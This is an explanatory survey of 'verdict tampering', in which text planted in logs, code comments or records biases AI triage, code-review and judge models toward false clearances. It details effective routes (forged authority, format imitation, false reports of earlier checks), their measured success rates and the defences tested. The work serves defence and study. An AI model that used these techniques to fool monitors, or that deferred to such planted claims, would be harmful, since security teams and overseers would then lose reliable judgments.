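# Verdict tampering: injected text that biases an AI's judgment

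## What verdict tampering is

Verdict tampering is planting text in material that an AI model will judge, to make the model return a false judgment that looks like an ordinary one. The material may be a server log, an email, a computer program or a job application. Whoever plants the text usually has a stake in the outcome.

In a simple case from computer security, an intruder sends a web server a request that tries to trick its database into handing over records. The server logs every request, and several fields of the log entry hold exactly what the sender supplied, such as the address requested, the name of the browser and perhaps an attempted username. The intruder has added to one of these fields a false statement that the security team has already approved the entry. When a language model later sorts the log into attacks and harmless traffic, it reads the false approval along with the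 attack. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with synthetic log entries and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When the entries carried a forged claim of authority and the model worked from a bare prompt, it labelled 68% of the attacks harmless. The intruder needs no password or prior access to the network, because the false approval arrives in the same request as the attack.

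### Instructions and material in one stream

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The developer's instruction to sort the log, the log entries and whatever the model has written so far are all in that one sequence. Developers put markers around each part to show where it came from, and they train models to follow instructions in some parts and use the others only as information. Training makes this behaviour likely, but the model's design doesn't enforce it.

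In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can fix that flaw by sending commands and values to the database separately, so that it never runs a value as a command. They can't separate the two in a language model, because it treats everything as text to continue. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

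An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives some idea of what happens inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the markers that a model uses for its different speakers, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then put a short conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, inside the markers for user text. The classifier still attributed the reasoning to the model with 85% probability and to the user with 2%, so how the text sounded had outweighed its label. If the same holds for log entries, a model may give a note that sounds like a colleague on the security team as much weight as a note from a real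 colleague, whatever field it arrives in.

A prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to steer its output. The injection is indirect when it arrives inside material the model has to process, so the attacker never interacts with the model. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

### Triage and advisory models

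Triage is the first sorting of cases into those to investigate and those to close. Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and software companies now sell models that do this sorting. One is Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which starts work when an alert arrives. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it records that classification and resolves the alert, but if it judges the alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for a human analyst. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a similar product that outputs a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level and a written summary. Google's agent takes about a minute on average to investigate an alert, and stops early if its first assessment rates the alert low risk.

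An advisory model judges a case and reports to a person or a queue, without acting on the case itself. Its verdict may be a label, a score, a stated confidence, a summary or a recommendation. Microsoft's agent is a borderline example. The permissions Microsoft lists for email alerts let it read messages and manage alerts, so it can close an alert, deciding who looks at the case. Those permissions do not let it delete a message or disconnect a computer.

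### Three conditions

Verdict tampering occurs when text written by an outsider turns an AI's correct verdict into a false one, and the output still looks like a normal verdict.

"Outsider" means someone with no say over the verdict. A supplier whose invoice the model checks is an outsider, even if the supplier has a login to the company's systems.

The condition about the verdict needs some care, because a verdict can change without becoming false. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge the Judge*, write it out for programs that act on a model's judgment. Let *d* be the decision without the attacker's text, *d′* the decision with it, and *d\** the correct decision, which someone has established independently. If *d* ≠ *d′*, the decision has flipped. They count the flip as a confirmed hijacking only if

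*d* = *d\** and *d′* ≠ *d\**.

A model fails this test if it gets the case wrong with or without the text, or if the text happens to push it towards the right answer. An experimenter who built the cases knows all three values. A security team usually has only *d′*, so it can find planted text in a log and establish that someone attempted tampering without knowing whether the attempt worked.

A tampered verdict can look more reassuring than an honest one. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) took a private copy of the open-source project strapi and submitted a change that removed the fix for a known security hole. The change's description contained a bogus mathematical proof that it was safe. The reviewing model gave the change ten out of ten for security and praised the analysis.

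### Neighbouring failures

Most research on prompt injection concerns models that act, such as an assistant that forwards private files or a coding tool that runs a command. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an invoice that a user wants summarised. One planted instruction tells the assistant to pay the invoice, an extra action that a monitor can block. Another tells it to report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. This false total is part of the summary the user asked for, so a monitor that checks only which tools the assistant used won't detect it. Verdict tampering is of this second kind. Much of the usual advice on containing prompt injection is to limit what the model can do, which helps little here because an advisory model can already do little beyond giving advice.

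Other planted text is meant to stop the model altogether. Some malware, for example, contains text designed to make a model analysing it refuse or abort. If this works, the case has no verdict, and software can count such cases and pass them to a person.

An attacker can also use a computer search to find strings of characters that push a particular model towards an answer but mean nothing to a human reader. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, distinguish these opaque triggers from text that makes a claim about the program under review. The damage to the verdict can be identical, so the distinction is partly a matter of convenience. But it matters for defence, because a reviewer can check text against the evidence only if it makes a claim.

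Verdict tampering leaves the model unchanged, so its influence ends when the injected text is removed. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds examples that teach the model an unwanted behavior, which lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model.

Models also misjudge cases that no one has tampered with. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of alert triage, about 10% of verdicts changed between two versions of a case for reasons other than the planted text. Simple planted commands changed far fewer. In the harsher of two tests, they led one model to close one case and to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. A wrong verdict on an entry containing suspicious text is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the error.

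### Hard cases

If a script contains a true comment that says "this script is safe" and the model clears it, the verdict is correct and nobody has tampered with it, but the model may still have cleared the script for a bad reason, such as trusting the comment. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 247 files with known security flaws and 250 repaired files, and varied what the prompt said about them. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged almost every file, catching 97.2% of the flawed ones and passing only 3.2% of the repaired ones. When the prompt asserted that the code was free of a specific type of flaw, the model passed 98.0% of the repaired files and caught only 3.6% of the flawed ones. The assertion determined the verdict in both cases, although it was true of the repaired files. Claude Opus 4.5 was much less affected, and its detection rate fell by 6.9 percentage points. The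 researchers wrote the assertion into the prompt themselves, so these figures measure how far an unsupported claim can move a model and are weaker evidence of what an outsider's comment would do.

Now suppose the comment gives no order but falsely states that another part of the program has already ruled the danger out. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested comments like this, some of which cited invented test results, on four AI systems that look for flaws in code. An automated attacker revised each comment based on the system's replies. On 125 flaws of one common type, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against every system. The comments did not change the program's behaviour, and the systems had recognised the flaws without them. The attack therefore meets all three conditions for verdict tampering.

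Whether verdict tampering is also prompt injection depends on the definition. David C's account requires data that the model carries out as an instruction, which excludes a false comment because it contains no instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts planted content as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In the paper's example, a buyer wants a refund for a damaged item, and the user has told the model to go by the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence states that the authorised figure is $1,074.99. That is an injection, even though it reads as a plain statement of fact. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for the buyer's own reasons.

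The authority test suits verdict tampering better than a test of wording. A programmer does not get to decide whether their own program passes a security review, however they word a comment in the code. But authority can be hard to judge from the case alone. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The sentence is harmless if the approval exists and an attack if it does not, and the email does not contain enough information to tell which. A model that disregards every such claim will also disregard the true ones. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the user name the deciding source in every test case. Real triage instructions may not be so explicit, and some cases they do not cover will remain arguable.

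A persuasive but honest cover letter is not verdict tampering, even though the applicant wrote it, it may well raise the score, and the result looks normal. The employer asked for the letter to hear the applicant's case, and its claims are true. If the model gives too much credit for fluent prose, that is a fault in the model. But a hidden line that tells the model what score to give is tampering, because the score is for the employer to decide.

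Some injected text lowers a model's confidence without changing its label. Luo and colleagues studied software built on Jev, a model that returns structured choices and scores instead of free text. One trading program acted on any label with a confidence above 0.5. Bad market news produced a negative label with a confidence of 0.70, but text planted on a web page lowered the confidence to 0.16, so the program did not act on the warning even though the label was still negative. A stated confidence is part of the verdict, so changing it can count as tampering, but it is less clear what makes a confidence false. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) ran 510 cases on the same model and found that planted text raised the probability of the attacker's preferred option by 0.043 on average, but the model chose that option in only nine cases. Shifts of that size will mostly not affect the outcome.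 A workable rule is to count a change of confidence as tampering when it alters what happens to the case, for instance by lowering the confidence below the level at which a person would review it.

### A failure without an alarm

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets in), availability (keeping services running) and integrity (keeping information correct). Verdict tampering is a narrow failure of integrity, because only the AI's judgment about the attack is wrong. The log still records the attack accurately, so anyone who went back to the entry could correct the judgment.

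The trouble is that the judgment decides whether anyone goes back. A verdict and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | The case is harmful | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The model judges it harmful** | Correct detection: an analyst investigates | False alarm: an analyst investigates and finds nothing |
| **The model judges it harmless** | False clearance: the case closes and the harm continues | Correct clearance: the case closes |

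Microsoft's and Google's agents mark an alert "false positive" when they judge that the detector raised a false alarm. If the alert was for a real attack, that mark is a false clearance.

An analyst who investigates a false alarm loses some time but can discover the mistake. A false clearance is harder to catch because the case is closed and looks the same as those cleared correctly. The agent attaches an explanation, but it comes from the same model that read the planted text, and an analyst who opens the file may rely on it too readily (automation bias).

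Clumsy tampering tends to end up in the top row of the table. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the stronger of the two models responded to planted commands by raising cases to malicious, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that crude attempts to sway a code reviewer could make it suspicious. Those cases reach a person, but a successful attempt gets its case closed, so failures are probably overrepresented among the attempts a security team knows about.

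## How embedded text changes a label, a summary or a recommendation

Planted text changes a verdict when the model gives it weight that should go to another source. The text can be written as a command, a claim of authority, an imitation of the surrounding format, or a report that somebody has already checked the case. Each method depends on a different mistake by the model, and some work far better than others.

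### Four routes to a false verdict

A plain command tells the model to disregard its task or return a particular label, without giving any information about the case. If it works, the model has treated the presence of an instruction as proof that it came from someone entitled to give one. Developers train models against the best-known wordings, and such commands now often fail, but that doesn't mean the model can tell who wrote them. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may resist because it recognises that the text came from outside, or only because it recognises a familiar attack, which doesn't help against new wording. They made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent to leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity showed the least confusion about the source of the planted text, and 70% of the time when it showed the most.

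An attacker can falsely attribute injected text to someone with authority, such as a security administrator who has approved the entry. The model treats the job title as proof of identity, although anyone can type one. The claim can work even if it has nothing to do with the case being judged. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical programs and changed only the surrounding text, for instance by saying that a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer wrote the code. Changing the author's reputation moved the models' verdicts by 18.4% on average, and changing a stated earlier verdict moved them by 23.5%. Most models became less likely to flag code after a reassuring cue, but a few became more likely to. The share of flagged programs that had a flaw stayed almost flat, so the cues changed how readily the models flagged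 code but didn't make them better at telling flawed code from sound code.

In format imitation, the injected text copies the layout that the software puts around the material, so the log entry seems to end and a finished verdict or an analyst's note seems to follow. The model treats the layout as proof of where the text came from. Ye and colleagues isolated this effect in a different setting. They forged text in the style of a model's own reasoning to make the model comply with harmful requests, and succeeded 61% of the time. When they rephrased the same arguments without that style, the rate fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, so the style accounted for nearly all of the effect.

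The remaining route is a false report that a tool, a test or an expert has already found the case safe, which the model accepts as if it were the evidence itself. This is the hardest of the four routes to rule out, because genuine case files contain such reports and a sensible reviewer uses them. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested code-checking systems, the systems cited false analysis results in code comments as grounds for calling code safe, without checking those results against the code. The successful comments attributed the program's safety to something outside the submitted code, which the system could not inspect. The most resistant of the four systems had training that encouraged it to reason step by step from the visible code.

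Real attempts can combine these routes. A forged approval from an administrator, for example, both claims authority and reports a check.

### An experiment with security logs

Pandey and Bhujang compared several of these routes on the same model and the same kind of material. They used a program to generate log entries with the field names and attack types of two public datasets. The attacks included attempts to trick a database, run commands on a server and log in with stolen passwords. Each condition had 200 entries, 120 recording attacks and 80 harmless. They added one piece of text to each attack entry, in a field that an outsider could have written, and left the harmless entries unchanged.

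The added text was a plain command, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the surrounding format, or a command disguised as encoded data. GPT-4o-mini then had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. For labels, the researchers measured the suppression rate, the share of harmful cases labelled harmless when injected text was present. A recommendation counted as a success for the attacker if it advised no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as one if it accepted the planted statement, left out the attack or concluded that the entry was harmless despite contrary evidence in the log.

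They ran every combination under four conditions of defence:

- No defence: the prompt gave the model a role and the raw log fields.
- Marked fields: tags surrounded each field, and the prompt stated that the contents were untrusted data.
- Filter: marked fields, plus a program that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them.
- Fixed output: marked fields, plus a restriction of the answer to a few permitted labels or prewritten sentences.

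The table gives the attacker's success rate in 36 of the 48 conditions. It leaves out the commands disguised as encoded data, which failed every time.

| Task | Injected text | No defence | Marked fields | Filter | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Plain command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Format imitation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
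| Summary | Plain command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Format imitation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Plain command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Format imitation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Plain commands never produced a false label, even with no defence. Newer models seem similarly resistant. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, fixed commands rarely changed a triage verdict, while plausible cover stories were more effective.

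The experiment had no condition in which attack entries arrived without injected text, so it doesn't directly show how often GPT-4o-mini would have missed them anyway. But the model labelled none of the 120 attacks harmless in the plain-command conditions, so it could evidently recognise them. The forged claim is therefore very probably why it labelled 68% of them, about 82 attacks, harmless in the false-authority condition.

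Marking the fields cut that figure to 15% (about 18 of 120 attacks), but fixing the output format as well brought it back up to 33% (about 40 of 120). The margin of error is roughly 7 to 9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model is more easily swayed by the forged claim when it must choose from a short list, but they didn't test this. A fixed format can't rule out a false verdict in any case, because "benign" has to be one of the permitted answers.

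### Why a monitor that reads labels misses a false summary

Format imitation was a weak attack on labels, but it succeeded 96% of the time on summaries when there was no defence. To label an entry, the model has to answer one question, whereas summarising it involves choosing which facts to include and how to express doubt. Planted text can influence each of these choices.

Almost none of these successes involved a false label. In the same condition, the rate of explicit "benign" labels was 0%. The model instead left out the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that looked for false labels would have reported no tampering, although about 115 of the 120 summaries were misleading. False authority produced explicit labels in 7% of summaries and succeeded in 49%.

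The zero seems to refer to a formal label, not the word itself, because the one successful summary that Pandey and Bhujang print uses the word in an ordinary sentence. A search for the word would have caught that summary, but it would not catch one that omits the attack, because detecting an omission requires checking the summary against the log. If the monitor is itself a language model, it will then read the planted text too.

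Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless". They didn't test the idea, but if the only support for closing a case is a field that the sender of the request filled in, a person or a simple program could see that without judging the attack.

Recommendations were harder to corrupt than summaries, with success rates of up to 39%. But the consequence is more direct, because each successful injection makes the AI advise doing nothing about a real attack.

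### How much the defences helped

Averaged over all tasks and all kinds of injected text, the attacker's success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed output. These averages include attacks that hardly worked even without a defence, so they understate how often the more effective attacks succeed. For false authority and format imitation alone, the defences roughly halved the average success rate in the table, from about 51% to about 24%.

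No defence was best in every case. Marked fields used alone did best against false authority in labels, and the filter did best against format imitation in summaries. The researchers didn't try the filter and fixed output together. Their tables cover only the attack entries, so it isn't clear how often each defence made the model flag harmless traffic. Such false alarms would matter a good deal to a team with more alerts than it can read.

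The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other systems. GPT-4o-mini is small, old and unusually easy to sway. The unsupported assertions that Alexopoulos and colleagues put in its prompt swayed it far more than they swayed Claude Opus 4.5. The logs were also invented. Real logging software cuts off long fields and rewrites unusual characters, which could make some injections less effective and others more so.

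The third limitation could instead make the study understate the risk, because Pandey and Bhujang's attacker wrote the text once and never saw a verdict. Alexopoulos and colleagues also began with fixed templates, which failed against two code-review tools running newer models. They then had a model revise the description of each change in response to the tool's reviews, working on a private copy of the project, and got 32 of 33 known security flaws past review. A tool's resistance to fixed text is therefore poor evidence that it will resist an attacker who can test and revise the text.

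### A simulated analyst that predicted the wrong attacks

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that contains no language model and returns verdicts at rates based on earlier research. They built it so others could test the experiment's code without paying for a real model. They compared its predictions with GPT-4o-mini's results in all 48 conditions.

It predicted 95% for format imitation in undefended summaries, close to the real figure of 96%. But it predicted that plain commands would suppress 92% of attacks in undefended labelling, and they suppressed none. Its average error was 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was only 0.22 for labels and 0.47 at best, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

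The simulator overrated plain commands because its rates came from studies of older models, on which such commands had worked well. A security team that tested its defences on the simulator would have focused on the one kind of attack that no longer worked for labels. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model too, so its results may not hold for newer ones.

### Deference to an earlier check

Three studies from autumn 2026 examine how models treat detailed false reports of an earlier check, or a record that stands in for one. Pandey and Bhujang did not test such reports. In all three studies, the researchers placed the misleading material where a system's operators would normally put genuine material. The studies therefore measure what happens once a model has accepted a report as legitimate. An outsider would first have to get the model to accept it.

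In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations from four vendors audit C and C++ functions. Each function came in a version with a known security flaw and a repaired version. An analysis program supplied notes on the checks that protect each risky operation, such as a check that a number lies within the bounds of a list. The researchers falsified some of these notes, giving flawed functions false assurances that the missing check was present and repaired functions false alarms that a check was missing or did not protect the operation. A careful reader could refute either kind of false note from the function itself. The study used 916 pairs of functions and 16,572 audits.

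The researchers wrote false assurances for a set of flawed functions. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of these functions when they carried true notes and 64% when they carried the false assurances. In a replication on seven other models, with a hypothesis fixed in advance, detection rates fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False alarms did no comparable harm. With them, deepseek-chat correctly cleared more of the repaired functions, 79% instead of 67%, because the alarm directed it to the operation in question, where it found the check.

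Accuracy alone can hide this effect, since a model that flags nearly everything has little room to move towards "flawed". Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

*shift from assurances* = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

*shift from alarms* = P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)

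Here P(safe | false assurance) is the share of "safe" verdicts when the notes contain a false assurance, and the other terms work the same way. Over the seven new models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim (+0.11), while false alarms shifted verdicts slightly away from theirs (−0.06). The difference between the two shifts, calculated before rounding, was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. If models simply followed whatever the notes claimed, the two shifts would be about equal.

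The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when the researchers asked it in a separate step to verify each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the individual claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. It could recognise most false assurances, but during an ordinary audit it usually didn't verify them. A model has less reason to search for a check when told that it exists than when told that it's missing. Two of the eleven models, qwen-plus and kimi-k2.6, disputed assurances somewhat more often than alarms.

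A gap in a trusted record can have a similar effect. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The models received descriptions of the old and new documents and, in some conditions, a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the record's entries, so it wrongly listed the old document as still in force for 24 outdated citations.

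| Model | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The model passed nearly all of the missed citations without comment. Changing the line to say only that no replacement was recorded, which was true, did not help the model catch them. These cases were not tampering in the sense used here, because the damage came from an omission by the record's keepers. But they show that a single line can stop a model from using evidence it already has.

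### When the model checks and defers anyway

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models that investigate before judging, because Liu and Gao's results might suggest that a model which investigates properly will be safe. The judges assessed whether another AI system had completed a task, and they could run code, query databases and open files or web pages. Each judge first assessed a case three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and had the judge assess the case three more times.

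Four AI judges each evaluated about 980 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate without the note, at 76.3%. When the note appeared only where it would contradict a correct verdict, Opus's accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 66.8%. Sonnet had produced the work under review in two of the five datasets, so a preference for its own work may have made it look steadier than it is.

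In one case, an AI system had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and that the other requirements were met, but then followed an injected note and failed the work, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three models compared the runs with and without the note and attributed 75% of Opus's harmful reversals, and 67% of Sonnet's, to this pattern of reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it. The two smaller judges more often cut their checks short or invented support for the note. For the two Claude models, longer investigations were associated with slightly more reversals.

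The content of the note mattered more than the mention of a reviewer. In a related test with Sonnet, telling the judge that the work contained specific errors had two to three times the effect of asking it to check for them. Naming a source without making a claim had about the same effect as adding irrelevant text of the same length.

Two details limit how far this applies to verdict tampering. First, the note usually sat among the judge's own instructions, where an outsider can't normally write. Moving it into the record of the work under review roughly halved its effect, which was still substantial. Second, notes claiming success, the kind someone would use to get a harmful case cleared, overturned fewer correct verdicts than notes claiming failure on four of the five datasets. The exception was a set of software repairs, where false claims of success overturned 36% of correct verdicts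 and false claims of failure overturned 21%.

This looks like the reverse of Liu and Gao's finding that assurances mislead more than alarms. The difference may come from how specific the claims were. Liu and Gao's false alarms named an operation, so the model could find the check there. The expert's note contained only the claim that some requirements were unmet, and a judge can nearly always find something to criticise in a long piece of work. If so, vague accusations and specific reassurances are the most worrying claims, but neither study tested this.

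### Telling a model to ignore such claims

One remedy is to instruct the model not to rely on anyone else's verdict. Brown and colleagues added a line to Sonnet's instructions warning that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. In this part of the study, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts without the added line, a higher rate than in the main experiment, and 5% with it.

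The warning line also removed useful corrections. The researchers always made the expert's note contradict the judge, so the note was right wherever Sonnet had been wrong on its own. Such notes corrected 30% of the wrong verdicts without the warning, but only 12% with it. Some of those corrections were luck. Across the four judges, about a third came from a new and decisive check that the note had prompted. In the rest, the judge had deferred to the note or reread evidence it already had.

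The other remedies did no better. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement lowered harmful reversals only to 16% and also lowered corrections to 19%. Written lessons drawn from the judge's past mistakes lowered harmful reversals to 8% and corrections to 13%. A second pass that reviewed failing verdicts preserved almost all the corrections (29%) but left harmful reversals at 16%.

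Shah and colleagues met the same trade-off. When they presented the incomplete record as an unverified note, or warned that it might omit replacements, three of the four models again caught most of the outdated citations, but they also raised false alarms again. With the record presented as authoritative, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of 48 citations of documents that had been updated but not replaced. It objected to 10 when the record was presented as an unverified note, and to 8 when there was no record. The record was correct about all of those documents. The warning seems to have made the models disregard the record, when it would have been better to compare it with the documents.

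Liu and Gao had more success when the model checked the notes in a separate call than when they only changed its instructions. Their best instruction, which presented assurances as claims still to verify, raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose the instruction. On new functions the rate rose from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. They then had the model check every note against the code in a separate call, and showed the auditing model which notes the code contradicted. This raised detection on new functions from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus the gain was half as large and may have been chance. The method needs a second model call for each audit, and it works only for claims that the available material can settle. For example, a forged statement that a manager has approved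 a login can't be checked against the log entry that contains it.

How many helpful corrections a simple warning loses depends on what else the model receives. Suppose a judge like Sonnet gets 75 of 100 cases right on its own, and every case arrives with a note that contradicts the judge's verdict. At the rates Brown and colleagues measured, the warning would save about ten correct verdicts and lose between four and five corrections. That is worthwhile, but probably a best case, because the researchers knew what kind of note they were defending against when they wrote the warning. A team that never passes earlier reviews to its model has few corrections to lose, but a team whose analysts routinely leave notes for the model has more, and would do better to keep those notes in a channel that outsiders can't write to.

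## How embedded text changes a model's confidence

A model's verdict usually comes with some sign of how sure the model is, and injected text can change that sign even when the verdict stays the same. People use "confidence" to mean at least three kinds of sign.

An option probability is a number the model computes for each permitted answer, such as 0.62 for "malicious" and 0.38 for "harmless". Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its answer, such as "85% confident". The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the option probabilities. The wording of the answer also conveys certainty, but without a number. "This is clearly routine traffic" and "this may be routine traffic" support the same label, but an analyst is more likely to look again after reading the second.

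Software can compare either kind of number with a threshold. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two vendors intend this to work. TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev, presents confidence as a way for software to decide when to act and when to ask for review. OpenAI's Decisions API returns probabilities and leaves the thresholds to the application's developer.

Whether a lower confidence score helps the attacker depends on what the system does when the score falls below its threshold. The trading program that Luo and colleagues attacked did nothing when confidence was low, so lowering the score was enough to stop it from trading. If a triage system sends uncertain cases to a person, the same change would lead that person to read the attacker's case.

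Teams also use scores to rank cases. Suppose a team can read 50 alerts a day. Today, 39 alerts score above 0.95 and another 60 score between 0.91 and 0.95. An alert at 0.95 is 40th in the queue. If planted text lowers its score to 0.91, it drops to 100th and nobody reads it that day, even though it is still labeled "malicious". The tone of a summary can have a similar but less predictable effect when an analyst skims a list and opens whatever sounds most urgent.

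### Why borderline cases are vulnerable

The same push has very different effects on different cases, which is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 0 when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. On this scale a piece of evidence of a given strength adds or subtracts the same amount wherever the case started. Suppose that some planted text subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of "malicious", and that the software closes any case below 0.5.

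| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.47 | The case closes |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.34 | 0.91 | The case stays open |

A shift of this size closes every case that started between 0.50 and about 0.65, and no case above that. Closing the case at 0.95 would take a shift of nearly 3, about five times as large. Lowering the threshold only moves the range of cases the text can close. With the threshold at 0.2, the same text would close cases that started between 0.20 and about 0.31.

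So text too weak to disguise an obvious attack may still hide an ambiguous one. An intruder who can make the attack itself less conspicuous can move it into the vulnerable band, where weak text is enough to change the verdict. The arithmetic assumes that planted text has an equally strong effect on every case, which some of the experiments below contradict.

### Small shifts in a decision model

Most of these experiments use decision models, which take a case description, a question and a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer. They write no text and typically respond in a fraction of a second. Jev, which appeared in September 2026, made them popular, and OpenAI and Microsoft soon offered their own. Vendors and researchers also call decision models System 1 models, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgment.

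When a model must choose from a fixed set of answers, planted text can't make it write a misleading summary or invent an action, but it can still shift probability from the right answer to a wrong one.

Wu and Lim gave Jev 510 cases from an existing collection of attacks on AI assistants. Each contained a user's request and the result of an earlier step, which included planted text asking for a harmful action. Jev had to choose the next step from three options, one of which was the attacker's. The planted text raised the probability of that option by only 0.043 on average, and Jev chose it in nine cases (1.8%). Jev's choice changed to one of the two wrong options in 3.3% of cases. Adding a standard phrase telling the model to disregard earlier instructions weakened the attack. The average shift fell to about 0.01, and Jev never chose the attacker's option.

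The researchers then let a program revise the text up to 24 times per case, guided by the probabilities Jev returned. The highest probability the program found for the attacker's option averaged 0.084, twice the starting figure. The number of successes, confirmed by fresh runs, rose only from nine to 18. Visible scores give an attacker useful feedback even when the choice doesn't change.

The pattern of successful attacks fits the log-odds example quite well. With the unrevised text in place, the safe option was less than about 0.1 ahead of the attacker's, or already behind it, in 13 cases, and the attack ended up succeeding in all of them. Where the safe option was further ahead, the attack succeeded in only one of 468 cases when the planted text was a small part of a longer document, and in four of 29 when it made up most of what Jev read. This is weaker evidence than the counts suggest,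 because the unrevised text had already succeeded in most of the 13 cases, and all 13 involved the same planted request, to dispatch an emergency service.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Vendors sell decision models partly on calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

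Changing only the form of an input does limited damage. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, altered inputs without changing the right answer. Decision models with at least four billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.030 and 0.087, compared with 0.144 for probabilities read from a single token of a text-generating model and 0.378 for answers written in a structured format.

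In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false claims, using 1,440 small arithmetic tasks. Each task was on a mock web page with the relevant figures, some answer buttons and a comment from an outsider. In one version the comment was neutral. In another it gave a wrong answer and claimed that someone had verified it, and in a third it misstated what the figures meant. The figures were the same in every version, so a model could always work out the right answer.

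Four decision models averaged 91.0% accuracy on the neutral pages. At least one of the two false comments produced the attacker's chosen answer in 81.2% of tasks. Average calibration error rose from 2.6% to 36.7% with false answers and to 36.1% with false interpretations. False answers cut Jev 1.13's accuracy from 94.8% to 36.8%, while its average confidence fell only from 93.0% to 83.4%.

A natural precaution is to accept only high-confidence answers. Li and colleagues applied this rule to Jev 1.13, and the table shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

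| Minimum confidence | Neutral comment | False answer | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 of 1,251 (0.7%) | 696 of 924 (75%) | 586 of 700 (84%) |
| 0.95 | 2 of 1,091 (0.2%) | 464 of 484 (96%) | 317 of 350 (91%) |

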